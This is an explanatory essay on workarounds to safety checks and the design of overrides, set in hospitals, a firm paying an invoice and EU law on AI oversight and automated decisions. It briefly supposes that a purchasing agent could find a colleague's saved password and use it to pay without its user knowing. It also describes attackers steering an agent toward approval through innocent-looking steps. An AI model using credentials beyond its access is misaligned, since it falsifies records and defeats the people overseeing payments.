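Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five US hospitals worked around the barcode systems used when giving medication. They interviewed staff and managers at all five, and followed nurses on their rounds at two. They sat in on meetings about the system, took part in one hospital's analysis of how it could fail, and examined logs of the warnings nurses had overridden. Nurses overrode warnings for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of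 the medications they charted.

The team identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts or scanners, or carried them on a belt ring. Others scanned the drugs for several patients in advance and took them round on one cart.

Most of the 31 types of cause that the team listed look more like practical obstacles than carelessness by nurses. Drug labels were smudged, torn or missing. Patients had soaked or chewed their wristbands. Scanner batteries ran out and wireless connections dropped. Some drugs had no barcode, and sometimes there was an emergency. The rule depended on every label being readable, but a nurse with a patient in pain still has to do something when the scanner can't read the label.

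Besides bypassing the check, the copied barcodes can make the record false. Suppose a nurse scans the copy on the doorframe and then gives the tablet to the wrong patient. The record shows that she scanned the right patient and the right drug at 14:05. The doctor on the evening round believes it, and so does an investigator a month later. If she had used the official override, the record would show that she gave the drug without a scan, and both would know to be careful.

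This makes a truthful log look worse than a false one. One ward might scan 90% of its patients and override the other 10%, while another reports 100% but takes half of its scans from copies on doorframes. A manager who judges the wards by their scanning rates will praise the second and send the first for training, where its staff may learn to scan copies too.

Later studies suggest that the barcodes are still worth having. *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon et al., 2010) compared hospital units that had barcode scanning and an electronic medication record with units that didn't. Errors other than bad timing occurred in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it.

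*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors* (van der Veen et al., 2018) is a study of 5,793 doses that researchers watched nurses give in Dutch hospitals. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. The most common workaround was not scanning anything (36%), followed by not scanning the patient because the patient had no wristband (28%). The study can't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a nurse in a hurry is more likely both to skip the scan and to make a mistake. But when nurses skip the scan because a wristband is missing, the remedy is to make sure that patients have wristbands.

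### An urgent invoice while Ben is on a plane

The supplier will cancel the 14,000-euro order at five o'clock unless the firm has paid, and Ben's flight doesn't land until nine. Ana can leave the payment refused, use an emergency override if the firm has one, or log in as Ben with the password he gave her in the spring.

| | Refusal | Override | Ben's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the supplier gets its money | After Ben lands | At once | At once |
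| Who checks the invoice beforehand | Ana and Ben | Ana | Ana |
| What the log shows | A refused payment, then an approved one | Ana paid alone and gave a reason | Ana requested and Ben approved |
| Is the log true? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who finds out that the rule didn't fit | Whoever reads the refusals | The reviewer | Nobody |

Using Ben's password is the worst of the three, although to Ana it looks much like the override. Both get the laptops delivered, and in both cases only one person has checked the invoice. But an override leads somebody to look at the payment the next morning, when the bank may still be able to stop it if the invoice is a fake. If Ana uses the password, the log wrongly shows that two people followed the rule, so no one has a reason to look. If the fraud comes to light in the autumn, Ben will have to explain an approval recorded in his name while he was on a plane.

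The workaround also gives the firm false evidence about its rule. Each time Ana borrows Ben's password, the log records a quick approval by Ben. The finance director concludes from the log that the rule causes no delays, and keeps it.

Refusal is often better than it looks. Ana can ring the supplier, explain that the approver is travelling and ask for a day, and most suppliers would rather wait than find another buyer for twelve laptops. Refusal is clearly right if the invoice gives a new bank account, because an urgent demand, a new account number and an absent boss are what Ana would see if someone were trying to defraud the firm.

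The override is meant for the remaining cases, where the supplier really won't wait and the loss would be serious. If Ben is the only other approver, one large payment in five has to wait for him, or about 50 a year. If one in ten of those is truly urgent, the firm needs about five overrides a year. A reviewer can look at five cases properly, ring the supplier about each, and ask Ana what happened. If she uses the override for all 50, she will use it about once a week, and it will start to become routine, as the hospital's exceptions did.

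The firm can keep the number down by limiting what the override covers. It might allow one only for a payment of up to 20,000 euros to a supplier it has paid before, into the same bank account. Software can check these conditions, and they exclude most of the frauds without anyone having to judge how urgent the payment is. The alert should go to Ben and the finance director, and neither Ana nor anyone who works for her should do the review. A deputy for Ben would make most of the five overrides unnecessary.

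Ana's agent shouldn't be able to use the override for her. An agent can write a fluent, specific reason for any payment in a second or two, however many it has already written. The reason is useful to a reviewer partly because a person had to stop, think of it and put their name to it. The agent can draft the rest of the request and attach the supplier's emails, but Ana should write the reason and submit the request.

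Agents also make borrowed passwords more dangerous. Ana knows that using Ben's login is wrong, and she may hesitate. If her agent can read her saved passwords and she tells it to get the invoice paid by five, it might find Ben's login and try it, and she might never know. Whatever the firm decides about overrides, it should prevent agents from accessing people's credentials.

The firm could also stop Ana from borrowing Ben's login, for example by requiring his fingerprint for each approval. If it does only that, she still has an invoice due at five o'clock and may look for another way to get it paid, such as having it split into two payments below the limit. A firm that wants to prevent people from sharing passwords should have the override working first.

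## Who may override or change the rules, and what the law requires

Whoever at the buying firm sets the limit on Ana's emergency override at 20,000 euros could also raise it to 200,000. Changing a rule can do more damage than any single payment, so a firm that wants its rules to bind everyone needs a rule about who may change them. But somebody must be able to change that rule too, and so on without end.

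### Rules about who may edit rules

The Imperial College framework, which applies the same rules to people and programs, stores each policy as an object in the system, much like an invoice or a printer. A rule can have any object as its target, so one policy can control who may change another. Lupu and colleagues use this to separate the power to change what a job allows from the power to decide who holds the job. The buying firm might write the two like this:

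```
edit_1    A+  policy_editors    { change() }             purchasing_rules ;
assign_1  A+  department_heads  { include(), remove() }  purchasing_staff ;
```

Someone who can assign people to roles or edit the policy, but not both, would struggle to commit fraud. A department head can put a cousin into purchasing, but the cousin still needs Ben's approval for large payments. A policy editor can remove that requirement, but then has to find someone in purchasing willing to make the payment. Lupu and colleagues suggest a role administrator who can create, change and delete roles, while other managers can only assign their subordinates to roles or remove them from roles.

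They also experimented with "meta-policies", which are policies about policies. In their example, nobody who can authorise payment of an invoice may also sign cheques. The check compares the people covered by the two permissions and fails if anyone appears in both. The meta-policy also limits editors. Although "edit_1" lets them change the rules, an editor who gave Ben both permissions would break the meta-policy.

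If the firm keeps "edit_1" among the purchasing rules, the policy editors can rewrite the rule that makes them editors. If the firm keeps it somewhere else, it needs an "edit_2" to control who may change "edit_1", then an "edit_3" to control who may change "edit_2", and so on. Each extra level helps a little, since fewer people have any reason to change it, but no number of levels removes the problem. Whoever runs the server can also probably open the file and change the text without passing through any enforcement point.

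### Three ways to end the regress

The simplest arrangement is to let one administrator, such as the finance director, change any rule. Staff then know whom to call when a rule misfires, and a firm of twelve people may have no better choice. But the director can avoid any rule by changing it. For example, the director could raise the payment limit, pay an invented supplier and then restore the limit. A log would show all three steps, provided someone else controls it.

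The firm could instead require several people to agree to any change, including a change to this requirement. That is circular, but it works, because nobody can get out of the circle alone. The firm still has to choose the numbers. With the same 80% availability as for the payment approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Who must agree to a change | Chance that enough people are available | Smallest groups that could abuse the power |
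|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 3 individuals |
| Any 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 3 pairs |
| All 3 | 51.2% | 1 group of three |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 10 pairs |
| Any 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10 groups of three |

Adding people makes it easier to change a bad rule quickly, but it also gives a dishonest editor more possible accomplices. Requiring everyone to agree carries a further risk that the 51.2% doesn't include. If one of the three leaves and the firm closes their account, nobody can change any rule again, including the rule that all three must agree. The firm should decide in advance how to replace a missing editor. It should also count votes by person rather than by account, so that Ben's agent can't supply the second vote.

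An outside body, such as a regulator or a court, ends the regress differently because nobody at the firm can remove its powers, but it is slow. In October 2018, a woman identified in court papers as OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse because the credit agency SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had calculated her score. According to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions to the CJEU in October 2021. The CJEU answered in December 2023 and left the Wiesbaden court to finish the case.

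Outside bodies also have overseers. The CJEU noted in OQ's case that courts can fully review a regulator's decision. After the Horizon convictions, Parliament had to overrule the courts. The chain of oversight ends, if it ends at all, with an institution whose rulings people accept, and a firm can't create that acceptance by writing another policy.

Most firms will probably need all three arrangements. One administrator can manage the printer rules, while changes to payment limits should require two people. If the people who can change the limits are under suspicion, only an outsider should be able to change them.

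### Stopping an agent and permitting it

Ana could override the rules either by stopping her agent from making a payment they allow or by making the system let through a payment they forbid. There is a good case for letting almost anyone stop an agent but letting only a few people permit forbidden actions.

One reason is that the firm can usually send a payment the next day if it was stopped by mistake, but may never recover one sent by mistake. Another is that people who want to steal from the firm need a payment to go through and seldom gain by stopping one.

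The person who permits an action also needs to know more than the person who stops it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that human approval settles whether one action is acceptable, but the violation may lie in the steps that led to it. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads confidential figures and then emails an outsider may have leaked them. Someone who permits the email has to know what the agent read beforehand, while a suspicion is enough to stop it. Kaptein and colleagues add that an attacker can steer an agent to the approver through a series of steps that each look innocent.

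Cedar makes this arrangement easy to build, because one matching "forbid" outweighs every permit:

```
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action,
  resource
)
when { context.stopped };
```

The firm could let anyone in purchasing set "stopped" to yes. Setting it back to no lets the agent act again, so the firm might reserve that for someone who has looked into why a colleague stopped it.

The power to stop a subject should be widely shared only when the subject is an agent. An agent loses nothing when somebody stops it, but a person can lose a day's wages or a job. If anyone in purchasing could also lock Ana out of her account, a colleague with a grudge could do her real harm.

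### When stopping does harm

Stopping an AI agent can be dangerous. Suppose an agent in an intensive care ward adjusts the flow of a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. A doctor visiting from another ward sees an odd reading and presses stop. If the drug stops flowing, the patient may collapse within minutes. If the pump keeps its last setting and that setting was wrong, the patient keeps getting the wrong dose. If control passes to a nurse, she has to be nearby and practised at adjusting the drug herself. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude, and they lost control of the plane after its autopilot disconnected.

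The hospital could let only the ward's own staff press stop. This would prevent some mistakes, but if the agent really is giving an overdose, the visiting doctor may be the only person who has noticed.

It is better to let anyone end the agent's control, but to decide beforehand what the pump does next. For example, it could switch to a rate that the patient's doctor set that morning and sound an alarm for the nurse.

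This only works if there is a safe fallback. If there isn't, a decision to stop is as serious as a decision to permit, and the hospital could reasonably require a second clinician to agree. It might also conclude that an agent shouldn't be running the pump.

An employee who is angry with the firm could also deliberately misuse the power to stop an agent, for example by stopping the payroll agent on the day before payday. But the employee's name would be in the log, and the finance department could run the payroll by hand, so a sanction is probably enough.

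### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act settles some of these choices for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The agent that runs the pump could well fall under these rules, but an agent that buys laptops probably doesn't.

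The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can monitor and control it, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults and remember that people tend to rely too much on such systems. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Stopping it this way must bring it to a halt "in a safe state", so a button that simply cuts off a patient's drug would not comply.

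Reversing an AI's output can cause an action as well as stop one. If a credit system recommends refusing a loan, an overseer who reverses the recommendation may cause the bank to grant it. As a matter of interpretation, though, Article 14 gives the overseer power over the AI's conclusion and doesn't exempt anyone from the bank's own lending rules, so if loans above a certain size need two signatures, the overseer's decision doesn't remove that requirement.

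The same article also restricts people. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system, and it matches a visitor to a man who is banned from the ground. The guard on duty can disregard the match on his own, but he can't throw the visitor out because of it until a second person has confirmed it. This is much the same imbalance as the one between stopping an agent and permitting it.

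The two must be "natural persons", so an agent can't be one of them, unlike on GitHub, where Copilot can now supply an approval. But the rule is looser than the firm's payment rule in one respect, because a recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets the person operating the system be one of the two. The guard who ran the search can therefore confirm his own match and needs only one colleague to confirm it too.

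The two-person requirement also has a large exemption. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A mistaken identification can do far more harm in these areas than at a football stadium, so the requirement's value as a safeguard depends heavily on how often lawmakers use the exemption.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

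### When a machine's refusal becomes a legal matter

Article 14 protects people indirectly, by giving powers to the overseer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives rights to the person whom the machine has refused, and it already applies. In OQ's case, the CJEU set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
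2. It is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them similarly significantly.

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. An organisation may decide automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. So the organisation can limit who may overrule these decisions, but it must give someone the power to do so.

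A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The Court held that producing a score with that much influence is itself a "decision", rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied scores and its clients made the decisions. Otherwise, the bank couldn't explain the score, because it hadn't calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. The Wiesbaden court still had to establish whether German law contained a valid exception.

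The ruling probably matters for policy systems too, though this is an interpretation. If a firm buys risk scores from a supplier and its own software locks out anyone who scores badly, the law may treat the supplier as having made the decision.

Article 22 may still apply when a person makes the final decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reads the judgment as reaching beyond cases in which automated decision-making is the only component. For example, if software recommends suspending employees and Ben approves every recommendation without reviewing it, Article 22 may still cover those decisions. But the Court didn't say how carefully a person has to review them.

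The stakes can be fairly low. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU's February 2025 ruling dealt mainly with the explanation she was owed. According to Mondaq's summary, *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A message reading "denied by policy" wouldn't meet this requirement.

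The scope of Article 22 may still change. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported that another Austrian dispute, about an online retailer's risk scoring, was on its way to the CJEU. The European Commission has also proposed rewriting the article, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) says the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The European Parliament had not decided its position when the business group EACCNY reviewed the reform, and the existing rules remain in force until the institutions agree.

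### Workers whom an app suspends

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions to block drivers' accounts, following a complaint from 2020. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that Uber's software had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human involvement. Some of these deactivations were only temporary, but the authority found that they affected drivers significantly, because a blocked driver can't take rides. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a decision, Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports.

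The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives these workers more protection than the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a platform that can rely on an exception may let software suspend someone and offer a human review afterwards. Under the directive, only a human can decide to suspend or fire a worker (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems judge their performance. Workers can ask for a human review of other significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

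Some evidence suggests that software gets suspensions wrong quite often. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The figures are self-reported, and Human Rights Watch wants laws like the directive, but even a much lower error rate would be serious for the people affected.

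A human decision also helps when the rule itself ignores something important, even if software applies it correctly. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced workers' access to shifts when they had missed work, whatever the reason, including illness or a strike.

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most EU countries don't yet have theirs, which were due by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

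Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft on the eve of the deadline. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) noted a month earlier in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had pressed the government for a bill. The main provisions of the Czech law should apply from 1 January 2027, according to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*.

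Countries that remain late in putting a directive into national law may be fined. In 2025 the CJEU fined Germany 34 million euros for its delay with a directive that protects whistle-blowers. In the meantime, a driver in Berlin suspended by an app can still rely on the GDPR, but may have to wait as long as Uber's drivers did.

### Refusals that these laws probably do not reach

Most refusals that a policy system issues are far less serious than losing a livelihood. The answers below are interpretations based on the three conditions and the cases above, and a court could disagree with any of them.

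| Refusal | Does GDPR Article 22 apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system makes Ana wait for Ben | Probably not | She loses little, and the rule assesses the payment and not her |
| The system locks Ana out for an hour after several wrong passwords | Probably not | The effect is brief and she can get back in |
| A record system refuses to show a nurse a patient's file | Probably not | It limits one task and leaves her job and pay alone |
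| Software bars Ana from buying for a month because of a risk score, and she loses a bonus | Possibly | It assesses her conduct and costs her money |
| Software rejects a loan application that a person's agent submitted | Probably | The refusal affects the person behind the agent |
| Software suspends a driver's account | Yes, according to the Dutch regulator | The driver can't earn, though Uber disputes the decision |

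The system's refusal to give the nurse access could seriously harm the patient. But the decision was about the nurse, so Article 22 seems poorly suited to the patient's complaint. The hospital's emergency override and the law on medical negligence are more likely to help.

Article 22 protects people, not companies. If the buying firm's software removes the supplier from its list, the supplier can't rely on the article, although a self-employed person selling laptops under her own name might be able to.

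The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover Ana, who is an ordinary employee of the firm she buys for. The AI Act probably doesn't cover her payment either. That could change if the firm used AI to judge her performance, since employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas.

Small refusals can also add up. Suppose the payment system refuses Ana forty times in a year, mostly because Ben was out, and the firm's appraisal software counts each refusal as an attempted breach and cancels her pay rise. No single refusal affected her much, but the cancelled rise might well fall under Article 22. Somebody should read the forty entries before the firm cancels the rise.
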